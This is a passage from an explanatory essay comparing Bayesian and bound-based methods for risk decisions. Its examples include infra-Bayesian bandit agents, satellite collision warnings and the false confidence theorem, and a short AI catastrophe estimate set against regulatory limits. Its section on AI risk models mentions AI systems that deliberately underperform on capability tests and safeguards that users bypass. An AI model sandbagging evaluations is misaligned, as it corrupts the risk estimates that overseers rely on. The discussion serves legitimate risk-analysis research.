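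The amounts can be large. In another of Bradley and Steele's examples, two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the 20 marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would pay almost the whole expected gain from the bet, which is 1, to avoid learning which urn the marble comes from.

Bradley and Steele think that no sensible person would pay to stay ignorant, since anyone can ignore a useless fact. They therefore prefer a permissive rule that excludes only dominated options. After the report, this rule allows either buying or refusing the ticket. A person who expects to buy it anyway has no reason to silence the witness, but one who expects to refuse it might. Bradley and Steele prove that the rule sometimes permits paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it. This improves on the worst-case rule but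 is weaker than Good's guarantee.

Ignoring the report would solve the problem, because a person who commits in advance to buying the ticket whatever the witness reports has an expected gain of 0.05 for every value of the boxer's chance p. But once the report arrives, the worst-case rule requires the person to abandon that plan, even though it was the best one beforehand. The rule is therefore inconsistent over time.

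### What information is worth under bounds

*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, from July 2026, shows that information never has negative value for a person who follows the worst-case rule and evaluates plans in advance, provided the plans may ignore the information. If the person has to act on it, its value can be negative. In one example with payoffs of 1 and −1, a person can guarantee 0 without a signal but only −0.5 if required to respond differently to different signals.

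The paper also distinguishes the value of information to a person who follows a particular rule from the range of values that Bayesians would calculate using different priors in the credal set, which analysts might confuse. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and each action pays 1 in its own state and −1 in the other. If nothing is known about the state, Bayesians value perfect information at between 0 and 1, depending on their prior. Under the worst-case rule, its value is 2, because the guaranteed payoff rises from −1 to 1. The value falls to 1 if the person may toss a coin to choose the action, since this guarantees an average of 0 even without information.

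A medical application compares standard care with a drug that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Three estimates of the drug's effect, two of the risk of hospital care and two of hospital mortality give 12 distributions, and the credal set includes all mixtures of them. The value of perfect information per patient is as follows:

| Calculation | Value per patient |
|---|---|
| Reference distribution | £329 |
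| Range over the credal set | £84 to £514 |
| Worst-case rule | £189 |

If further research is worthwhile only when its value exceeds £250 per patient, it is justified under the reference distribution but not under the worst-case rule, and the range does not settle the question. Which treatment is better also depends on which of the 12 distributions is used. An analyst who looked only at those 12 would have put the top of the range too low, at £349, because the highest value occurs at a mixture of two distributions that makes the treatments equally good.

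### Learning agents that plan for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, tries to keep the worst-case rule while restoring consistency over time. Its update keeps a record of what the agent's plan would have earned in the cases that an observation has ruled out. In the example of the ticket, suppose the agent planned to buy after either report and then hears that the coin matched the fight. For a given p, the two parts of the plan contribute

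0.5p − 0.225 if the coin matched

0.275 − 0.5p if it did not

These always sum to 0.05. If the agent now refuses to buy, only the second part remains, and its worst case is −0.225, at p = 1. Buying is still better, so the agent has no reason to silence the witness. As with Sally's plan, the drawback is that the decision depends on something that can no longer happen.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small learning agent of this kind and tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" that give rewards with unknown probabilities. In one test, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, so past results are no guide. The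 infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Each Bayesian agent it was compared with was certain that each probability was at a particular end of its range, and some of them chose the first arm. The test is only weak evidence against Bayesian methods in general because, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior also chooses the second arm.

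A second test has a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior for which arm pays better, but assigns no probability to being in a risky world. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, the expected shortfall compared with an agent that knows everything:

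| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, no better than one with the correct prior, and much worse in worlds that were mostly safe. Each pull of the trapped arm in a risky world adds about 9.6 to the regret, and each needless avoidance of the better arm in a safe world adds 0.4. A Bayesian who knew which arm paid better would therefore avoid it whenever the probability of a risky world was above 4%. A prior of 50% would have been cautious enough, as would one that allowed a modest chance that the 1% was wrong.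 The experiment supports worst-case planning for an agent that may be confidently mistaken about a catastrophe, provided its designers accept worse performance in safe conditions.

### One plant under several rules

The objection that bounding methods have no decision theory is therefore wrong as it stands. They have several, some with axioms of their own. What they lack is an agreed way to choose between them, and the choice can decide a case. Take the plant with the three intervals, and suppose that a year of operation is worth 1 unit and an accident costs 10,000. Running the plant is then worthwhile if the accident probability is below 10⁻⁴, the tolerance limit. The rules give these verdicts:

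| Rule | Before the record | After 1,000 accident-free plant-years |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | refuse | refuse |
| Weighted mix, α = 0.5 | refuse | refuse |
| E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance | either | either |
| Bayesian, logarithmic prior | refuse | license |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | refuse | refuse |

With the weighted mix, the regulator would license the plant before the record only if α were below about 0.04. After the record, any α below about 0.35 is enough.

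A Bayesian can object that α is worse than a prior, because data can correct a prior but no observation could show that an α of 0.3 is mistaken. But data also narrow the bounds, and the narrower they are, the less α matters. A defender of bounds can add that α expresses how much caution a regulator wants. The regulator can set it once, in public, for all plants of a type, whereas a prior mixes that caution with the analyst's opinion about a particular plant. This argument works only if the regulator fixes α before seeing the bounds, because a regulator who chooses it afterwards can reach either verdict on this plant.

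## Satellite collision warnings: a case against the single probability

Once the regulator has chosen a prior, the Bayesian rule gives a definite answer about the plant. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, argue that such answers can be systematically wrong. Their example is satellite collision warnings, where poor tracking data alone can push the probability of a collision below the level at which operators act. They blame the rules of probability rather than a bad prior, and propose belief functions with a guaranteed error rate instead.

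### From tracking data to a collision probability

Two objects in orbit usually pass each other so fast that their relative motion is practically a straight line. An analyst can therefore study the encounter in a plane at right angles to that line, with the operator's satellite at the centre. The objects collide if the other one crosses the plane within a distance R of the centre, where R is their combined radius. Tracking gives an estimate of the crossing point with a normally distributed error. The analyst centres a normal distribution on the estimate and calculates the probability inside the circle of radius R.

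Real errors are usually much larger in one direction than in the other. If they have the same standard deviation s in both directions and the estimated miss distance is zero, the collision probability is

P = 1 − exp(−R² / 2s²)

Suppose R is 20 m and the best estimate is a direct hit. An error of 100 m gives a collision probability of 0.020, an error of 1,000 m gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, and an error of 2,000 m gives 5 × 10⁻⁵.

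Operators typically act, for instance by firing thrusters, when the probability reaches 10⁻⁴ (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*). *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) also mentions thresholds of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, and says that these guidelines evolved over decades with little regard to error rates. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴ and an error of 2,000 m, the operator would not act on a predicted direct hit. A predicted direct hit gives the highest probability of any estimate, so at this threshold no tracking result can trigger a warning once the error exceeds about 1,400 m.

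For an estimated miss distance d and an error much larger than R, the probability is approximately

P ≈ (R² / 2s²) exp(−d² / 2s²)

If the objects really are heading for a direct hit, the exponential term is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The share of such collisions that the operator misses is therefore about 10⁻⁴ divided by R²/2s², up to a maximum of 100%:

| Tracking error s | Highest possible collision probability | Direct hits without a warning |
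|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.020 | 0.5% |
| 500 m | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 12.5% |
| 1,000 m | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |

Carpenter and colleagues simulated 10,000 predictions of a direct hit with R = 10 m and an error of 100 m. The probability was below the 10⁻⁴ threshold in 2% of them, as the formula predicts. An operator who expected that threshold to miss only one collision in 10,000 would be wrong by a factor of 200.

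Analysts call this effect probability dilution. Hejduk and colleagues compare it to looking for two cars in a large car park. If we know the cars are at opposite ends, we can be confident that they are not side by side. They are also unlikely to be side by side if we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, but then we have no observation showing that they are apart.

Predictions made a week ahead have large errors, so the collision probability usually starts low, rises as tracking improves and drops once the data show a miss. But Carpenter and colleagues describe a close approach between TIMED, a working satellite that cannot manoeuvre, and the defunct Cosmos 2221, in which the probability kept rising until the objects passed each other without colliding.

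### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues show that dilution is a special case of a general result. Let Z be the data, θ the unknown quantity and Q_Z the probability distribution for θ that a method produces from the data. A proposition H is a set of possible values of θ. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, defines the false confidence rate as

FCR(α, H) = the largest value of P_θ( Q_Z(H) > 1 − α ) over all θ outside H

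The false confidence rate of a proposition H is how often, in the worst case, the method gives H a probability above 1 − α when H is false. According to the false confidence theorem, for any α and τ between 0 and 1, some proposition has a false confidence rate above τ. With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.99, for example, some false proposition gets a probability above 95% in more than 99% of repeated data sets.

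The theorem assumes that Q_Z is continuous, meaning that Q_Z gives zero probability to any single point or other set without length or area. The theorem holds for every prior that leads to a continuous distribution, and for non-Bayesian methods that produce one. The frequencies refer to repeated data with θ fixed, not to averages over a prior.

The proof starts with a small circle around the true value of θ. As the circle shrinks, its probability under Q_Z falls towards zero, so a small enough circle has a probability below α in nearly all data sets. Because probabilities are additive, the area outside the circle then has a probability above 1 − α, even though it does not contain the true value. In the satellite example, the circle has a radius of 20 m. With an error of 2,000 m, the probability of "no collision" is at least 0.99995 whatever the data, even if a collision is certain.

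With belief functions, a low belief in a collision does not imply a high belief in a miss, because mass can be assigned to sets that include both outcomes.

### Belief with a guaranteed error rate

Balch and colleagues want a method to be valid, which means that a false proposition rarely gets a high belief:

P_θ( Bel(H) > 1 − α ) ≤ α for every α and every false H

Liu and Martin applied much the same test to the coin and the fight. To meet it here, an analyst can start from confidence regions. A circle around the estimate with radius s√(−2 ln α) contains the true crossing point with a frequency of 1 − α over repeated tracking. The circles for different values of α lie inside one another, and they define a belief function in which the plausibility of any crossing point is

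exp(−(distance from the estimate)² / 2s²)

The plausibility of a collision is the highest plausibility of any point within R of the satellite. This is exp(−(d − R)² / 2s²) if the estimated miss distance d is larger than R, and 1 otherwise.

If the objects are on a collision course, the true crossing point lies inside the circle of radius R, so the plausibility of a collision is at least that of the true point. The true point's plausibility falls below α with frequency exactly α. An operator who dismisses an encounter only when the plausibility of a collision is below α therefore misses at most a fraction α of collisions, however poor the tracking is. Balch calls belief functions with this kind of coverage "confidence structures", and Martin calls the version with nested sets a "possibilistic inferential model".

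With R = 20 m and an estimated miss distance of 1,000 m, the two measures behave very differently:

| Tracking error s | Collision probability | Plausibility of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 300 m | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 |
| 700 m | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.38 |
| 2,000 m | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.89 |

The collision probability is below 10⁻⁴ both when the tracking is good and when it is very poor, but the plausibility is low only when the tracking is good. A plausibility of 0.89 means that the data give hardly any reason to rule out a collision. It does not mean that a collision is likely, since the belief in one is 0.

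Balch and colleagues also propose keeping the two objects' error ellipsoids from overlapping, a rule that needs no belief functions. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations from the estimate has a 0.113% probability of not containing its object. If the ellipsoids do not overlap, a collision requires at least one object to be outside its ellipsoid. By the Fréchet bound for OR, the probability of a collision is then at most 0.227%, whatever the dependence between the two errors.

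### Can a probability distribution avoid the problem?

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept the criticism of the Bayesian calculation but think a different probability distribution can solve the problem. A confidence distribution looks like a Bayesian posterior (the distribution of the unknown quantity given the data), but its intervals contain the true value at their stated rate. For satellites, the confidence in a collision is the probability that tracking would give a larger miss distance than the one observed if the true distance were exactly R.

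They simulated 100,000 data sets at each of several error levels, with R = 2 and a true distance of 1.99, so the objects just touch. Bayesian confidence in a miss rose as the error grew. The confidence distribution gave a miss more than 95% confidence in only about 5% of the data sets. With an observed distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, the confidence in a collision was 0.222, while the Bayesian probability of a collision was just under 0.05.

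In their reply, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, point out that the theorem covers confidence distributions too. These are reliable for one-sided propositions, such as "the distance is less than R", but not for all others. Suppose the true distance is 2, and consider the false proposition that it is either at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. With an error of 4 and an observed distance of 5, the confidence distribution gives this proposition a confidence of 0.96. Martin and colleagues convert the confidence distribution C into a plausibility for each distance δ:

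plausibility of δ = 1 − |2C(δ) − 1|

Belief in the false proposition is then 0, because some distance between 1.5 and 2.5 has a plausibility of 1. Martin and colleagues concede that a satellite navigator asks only the one-sided question, for which a confidence distribution is workable.

They also concede that one set of bounds for binomial data, built from a lower and an upper confidence distribution, suffers from false confidence. Reporting bounds is therefore not enough to prevent it. The analyst assigned masses to the plant's three intervals by judgement, and neither the theorem nor the remedy guarantees an error rate for them.

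Later work keeps this argument and develops the possibilistic remedy. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) identifies additivity as the root cause of false confidence, and *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) concludes that reliability in this sense requires imprecise probabilities. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) cites a result by Martin and Williams that with large samples the possibilistic answers become about as precise as standard statistical theory allows, so requiring validity sacrifices the most precision when data are few.

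### The cost in false alarms

With an error of 2,000 m, an operator who wants the plausibility of a collision below 10⁻⁴ can dismiss only encounters with an estimated miss distance above 8.6 km. Hejduk and colleagues counted how many of about 11,000 past encounters involving 12 NASA satellites would have required action under three rules. The first uses the ordinary collision probability. The second uses the highest probability that could result if better tracking reduced the error without changing the estimated miss distance. The third requires action whenever the 95% error ellipse touches the circle of radius R, much as Balch and colleagues propose.

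| Time before the encounter | Probability above 10⁻⁴ | Highest probability above 10⁻⁴ | Ellipse touches the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

Hejduk and colleagues conclude that satellites could not continue their missions under the ellipse rule. Manoeuvres use fuel, interrupt observations and sometimes go wrong. They add that Balch himself had said the rule might not be workable in operations.

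Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, found a larger difference in NASA data on about 75,000 encounters. They used a p-value, which is the probability, if the true miss distance were R, of an estimate at least as far from a collision, relative to the error, as the one observed. They prove that the collision probability never exceeds this p-value. With a threshold of 10⁻⁴ for both, the collision probability flagged 315 encounters and the p-value flagged 11,576, or 15% of the total. Raising the p-value threshold to 0.1 reduced its number to 5,246, but it then missed 79 of the original 315. The data contain no collisions, so they cannot show which warnings were useful.

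Using the same threshold for both measures puts the p-value at a disadvantage, since the two numbers mean different things. Carpenter and colleagues therefore compared them across all thresholds, using 19,317 real encounters, each altered to create one hit and one miss. When hits and misses were hard to tell apart, the p-value detected more hits for the same number of false alarms. When they were easy to tell apart, both measures did well. However, half of the test cases were hits, whereas real collisions are extremely rare.

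### Which proposition, and how often

Bayesians can reply that the theorem guarantees only that some false proposition gets a high probability, not that the proposition of interest does. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would rightly have been nearly certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. Martin answers that small sets can contain the truth and that many ordinary-looking propositions are affected too. Martin and colleagues left open in 2021 which propositions these are, and *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) took up the question. The Bayesian reply fails for the satellites because the proposition of interest is that the objects will miss each other, and the table of missed direct hits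 shows false confidence in that proposition.

A better reply is that the low probability is correct. The standard calculation is Bayesian with a uniform prior for the crossing point, although operators seldom say so. Carpenter and colleagues find this prior unconvincing over an infinite plane, but restricting it to the region that operators screen for close approaches usually barely changes the result. The prior probability of a collision is then typically around 10⁻⁶, so the tracking data have raised it 50-fold to reach the "diluted" figure of 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the prior matches the real spread of encounters, about 5 in 100,000 encounters given this probability will end in a collision.

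Whether the missed collisions count against the method depends on whether one averages over collisions or over all encounters. In a million encounters with R = 20 m, an error of 2,000 m and crossing points spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 20 km, there is on average one collision. The rule based on collision probability misses it, so the rule fails in 100% of collisions but in one in a million encounters. The valid rule with α = 0.01 would almost certainly catch it, but it requires action whenever the estimated miss distance is below 6.1 km, which happens in about 93,000 of the encounters. If a collision costs as much as 10,000 manoeuvres, as a threshold of 10⁻⁴ implies, the manoeuvres required by the valid rule cost more than nine times as much as the collision they prevent.

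A Bayesian can make this comparison and still require methods to be reliable. *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026), a post on Gelman's website, cites Donald Rubin's point that one can make an inference with Bayesian methods and then evaluate it by its error frequencies. But the evaluation here assumes that crossing points are evenly spread. If hits were 100 times more frequent than the prior implies, the valid rule would be well worth using despite its drawbacks. Operators can check this because they see many encounters and learn how most of them turned out.

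### Threshold or probability

The fault may also lie in considering only two options, manoeuvring and doing nothing. Suppose again that a manoeuvre costs 1 unit and a collision 10,000. If the estimate is a direct hit with an error of 2,000 m, doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.5, so the Bayesian does nothing. If further tracking can first reduce the error to 100 m, there is only about a 1.3% chance that the operator will need to manoeuvre. Including the small risk of a missed collision, the expected cost falls to 0.016. The operator should therefore be willing to pay up to nearly half the cost of a manoeuvre for the tracking, even though the collision probability is below the threshold for manoeuvring.

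The operator loses this option if they have to commit to a manoeuvre before better data arrive. Hejduk and colleagues put that deadline at about two days before the encounter. They admit that a low probability from poor data supports "no conclusion" about safety, but recommend treating it like any other low probability. Hejduk and colleagues estimate that debris too small to track accounts for about 95% of potential collisions, and operators already accept that risk. The analogy is imperfect because an operator can avoid only tracked objects. Their recommendation is reasonable because it spares operators the burden of extra manoeuvres.

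Reactors and other rare hazards offer no comparable stream of encounters against which to check a prior. After 1,000 accident-free plant-years, the logarithmic prior gives a probability of 0.84 that the plant with the three intervals complies with its limit. A plant just above the limit would produce the same record 90% of the time, so a valid method can give compliance a belief of at most about 0.10. Most of the gap comes from the test results and the engineering model, which are included in the prior but not in Martin's guarantee. The guarantee is meant for cases with no prior information. Martin admits these are rare in practice and has also worked on versions that use partial prior information. A regulator who trusts the engineering evidence has reason to prefer the higher figure, but its error rate depends on the quality of that evidence.

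## An AI catastrophe estimate compared with a yearly limit

There is no accident record for AI catastrophes, and little engineering evidence of the kind that supported the plant's three intervals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. Each published figure reflects one person's judgement about matters such as how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to align with human aims. Risk analysts have recently begun to break narrower harms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, into steps and estimate a probability for each. Even a very short calculation of this kind can put the risk above or below a limit, depending on the method.

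### Three uncertain factors

Suppose that someone tries to use an AI system for a mass-casualty attack in a given year with probability a. Two safeguards could stop the attempt, for example the system's training to refuse such requests and a separate filter on its answers. They fail with probabilities s₁ and s₂, and a catastrophe requires both to fail:

P(catastrophe) = a × P(both safeguards fail, given an attempt)

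If the safeguards fail independently, this is a s₁ s₂. Experts agree only that each of the three numbers lies between 0.01 and 0.1, and the tolerance limit is 10⁻⁴ per year. The main methods give these results:

| Method | Yearly probability of a catastrophe | Limit of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent log-uniform priors | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | met |
| Independent uniform priors | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | not met |
| Log-uniform prior, all three factors always equal | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | not met |
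| Bounds, safeguards fail independently | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | undecided |
| Bounds, dependence between safeguards unknown | 0 to 0.01 | undecided |

A log-uniform prior, which spreads probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, gives each factor a mean of 0.09 / ln 10, or about 0.039. A uniform prior gives each a mean of 0.055. This is only about 1.4 times as large, but cubing the mean makes the result nearly three times as large.

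The third row covers the case where one unknown, such as how capable the system is, raises or lowers all three factors together. High values then coincide and raise the average of the product, as with safeguards from the same unknown production batch. The bounds of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ still hold because they don't depend on how the analyst's uncertainties are related.

With a single interval for each factor, p-boxes and belief functions add nothing to these bounds. The belief that the system complies is 0 and the plausibility is 1. Suppose instead that, for each factor, the experts assign a mass of 0.5 to the range from 0.01 to 0.03 and leave 0.5 on the full range. Compliance is then certain whenever at least two factors are in the lower range, because 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 is 9 × 10⁻⁵. If the analyst treats the masses as independent and multiplies them, the belief in compliance rises to 0.5. The upper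 bound on the expected probability falls from 10⁻³ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is still above the limit.

### What a decision maker can learn from each result

A regulator can compare the figure of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ with the limit immediately. But the regulator cannot tell from the figure alone that an equally simple prior would put the estimate above the limit, or that the log-uniform prior gives a one in six probability that the true value exceeds it. The estimate also depends heavily on assuming independence. With both a and s₁ at their means of 0.039, the system complies only if the second safeguard fails in fewer than 6.5% of the cases in which the first has failed. Under independence, that share is 3.9%, so a fairly weak common cause would change the result.

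A regulator who receives the bounds learns that the experts' knowledge does not settle the question, but does not learn that the upper bound is correct only if all three factors are at their maximum. The upper half of the interval, above 5 × 10⁻⁴, contains only 0.5% of the probability under the log-uniform priors and 4.6% under the uniform ones.

The dispute matters much less for deciding what to do first. Halving the probability of an attempt halves every result in the table, including the lower and upper bounds. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that rough or lower-bound estimates may be enough to prioritize protective measures, whereas enforcing a limit may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds.

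### How published AI risk models handle uncertainty

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a procedure with six steps, which they developed mainly for cyberattacks:

1. Choose representative scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and method. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, most of which they discard as implausible or historically rare.
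2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors without AI.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
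6. Combine the answers into a distribution for the yearly risk.

The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. For each factor, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. They therefore give bounds, but the analyst fits a smooth distribution to each answer and draws random values from it. The final distribution shows how uncertain the experts are about the average risk, not how much the harm would vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that they probably underestimate risks dominated by rare, extreme events.

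They considered credal networks and Dempster–Shafer methods, which they say represent intervals cleanly, but chose Bayesian networks partly because the alternatives can require demanding calculations. This objection is weak for much of their own model. When a formula only requires several independent steps to all succeed, or at least one of several routes to succeed, evaluating it twice gives the exact bounds, as it did for the event tree.

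The width of the bounds is a better reason to avoid them. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors, each with an upper bound three times its lower bound. The upper bound on the product is then 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times the lower bound. If the factors instead have independent log-uniform distributions over the same ranges, the middle 90% of simulated results spans a factor of only about 27, because high values of some factors offset low values of others.

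This cancelling depends on the factors being independent. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independent parameters, but that this is "rarely justified", because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. If all ten factors rose and fell together, the middle 90% would span a factor of about 20,000. Ten parameters have 45 pairs, so modelling the connections is laborious, and Jackson and colleagues therefore argue for models with fewer parameters.

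Murray and colleagues capture part of the dependence by taking all the values in a simulation run from the same expert. This can change whether an estimate meets the limit. If one expert puts each of the three factors in the earlier example at 0.01 and another puts each at 0.07, averaging their answers factor by factor gives 0.04³, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the limit. Calculating each expert's result first and then averaging gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which does not. The second method is better here because neither expert thinks some factors are high and others low, but the average still does not show that the two experts' results differ by a factor of 343.

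Murray and colleagues also name a common cause that could affect every scenario. If testers fail to draw out an AI system's full abilities, or the system deliberately underperforms, the benchmark scores are too low and so are all the risks calculated from them. They expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once a model includes it, but theirs does not yet.

Checks on the numbers are at an early stage. In one test, the researchers altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot implausible values, at least in a familiar field, but the test involved only one person. Because a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, the researchers also asked a language model to play five different experts. Its estimates from two similar benchmarks differed by no more than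 3.6 percentage points, which is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to use AI systems to estimate the risk from systems of the same kind.

Other publications in the field also tend to favour Bayesian methods. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call them "the natural framework for AI risk" because analysts can update them as new test results arrive. They also recommend a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, which runs from identifying the worst case to presenting a family of risk curves, as Pilch did for the Sandia problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses a Bayesian network to estimate the probability of crossing a limit, with AI-assisted phishing as its example. For the three-factor system, that probability would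 be 0.17 with the log-uniform priors and 0.56 with the uniform ones. The regulator would then need a second limit, on the probability of exceeding the first.

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, are more favourable to intervals. In their example, an evaluator puts the chance that an AI system gives inaccurate information at 25% to 50%. They recommend adding a rating of the strength of the underlying knowledge, similar to the one Flage and Aven proposed. They stress that a low rating doesn't imply poor work, because even a careful assessment may have only weak knowledge to draw on. Their review of studies of AI hiring tools found that only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and that 75% of results had no estimate of variability. Hiring is very different from catastrophe, but if evaluators seldom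 report uncertainty even where data are plentiful, risk models that rely on evaluations lack important information about uncertainty.

### Harms that nobody has listed

All the results for the three-factor system concern one route to catastrophe. If all other routes together have a yearly probability u, the total probability is at most the sum of u and the probability of this route. With the log-uniform estimate of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ for this route, that sum stays within the yearly limit of 10⁻⁴ only if u is at most 4.0 × 10⁻⁵. The bounds also leave out the other routes, so an upper bound of 10⁻³ for one scenario is not an upper bound for the system.

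Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds on total risk. Murray and colleagues set the contribution of unmodelled routes to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that they cannot yet estimate total risk. A regulator has reason to act if an estimate of this kind exceeds a limit, but cannot conclude that the system complies if the estimate is below it.

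Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the central problem is that the usual rules of probability require a list of distinct events, and nobody can draw up a complete one for the most advanced AI. They propose that one group should write detailed catastrophe scenarios, that a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate their probabilities and costs, and that both groups should repeat the process regularly. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The exercise specified the street corner, wind direction and amount of explosive.

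The simplest version of their model treats the total loss up to time t as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the random number of catastrophes by that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. An analyst who relies only on past events would estimate both the number and the losses from a record that contains no AI catastrophes. Scenario writing moves events from the unimagined to the imagined, where underwriters can assign numbers to them. It can also lower an estimate, since a vague fear may look less probable once someone has to describe each step.

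The result is a probability distribution, so the proposal is closer to the Bayesian side. But a defender of bounds needs the scenarios just as much, because leaving out a route can make an upper bound too low. Neither approach provides a way to measure the routes nobody has thought of. An analyst can add an allowance for them, as in the third interval for the plant, but must again use judgement to decide how large it should be.

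### What the rules require

Established industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing may not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Under independence, the bounds for the three-factor system run from the British threshold for broadly acceptable risk to ten times the threshold for unacceptable risk.

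The main AI rules in late 2026 contain no comparable figure and do not specify whether an estimate should be a single probability, a confidence level or bounds. Jackson and colleagues found in September 2026 that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit call for risk assessments but largely leave the method open.

| Rule or framework | How it describes the risk | Form of the estimate |
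|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Combination of the probability and severity of harm | No method specified |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Limits set by the developer, with a safety margin | Score, matrix, probability distribution or another suitable format |
| California's SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe | No probability in the definition |
| xAI's framework | "Foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of a catastrophe | No probability |

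The EU Code comes closest to accepting bounds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, its examples include a matrix with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but a label such as "moderate" is also acceptable. The Code is voluntary, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* by the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter. The Code's safety margin is meant to cover uncertainties such as incomplete testing and safeguards that users bypass. If the margin for the three-factor system were a factor of two, the log-uniform estimate would no longer pass, because the limit is only 1.7 times the estimate.

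SB 53 concerns harms such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, or damage of $1 billion. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The severities are quite exact, but SB 53's "material" and the early RAISE Act's "probable" could mean almost any numerical probability.

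Company frameworks have the same imbalance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 0% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance as a severity and a probability, because its framework mentioned more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage but not how improbable these must be. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which require safeguards once an AI system can perform certain tasks. Ziosi and colleagues criticise these thresholds as a poor substitute for a limit on harm, and say that many developers measure only how much risk a new system adds to some baseline. If each release adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the yearly risk of its predecessor, each may look acceptable, but three releases together add more than the limit in the example.

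### Upper or lower confidence bound

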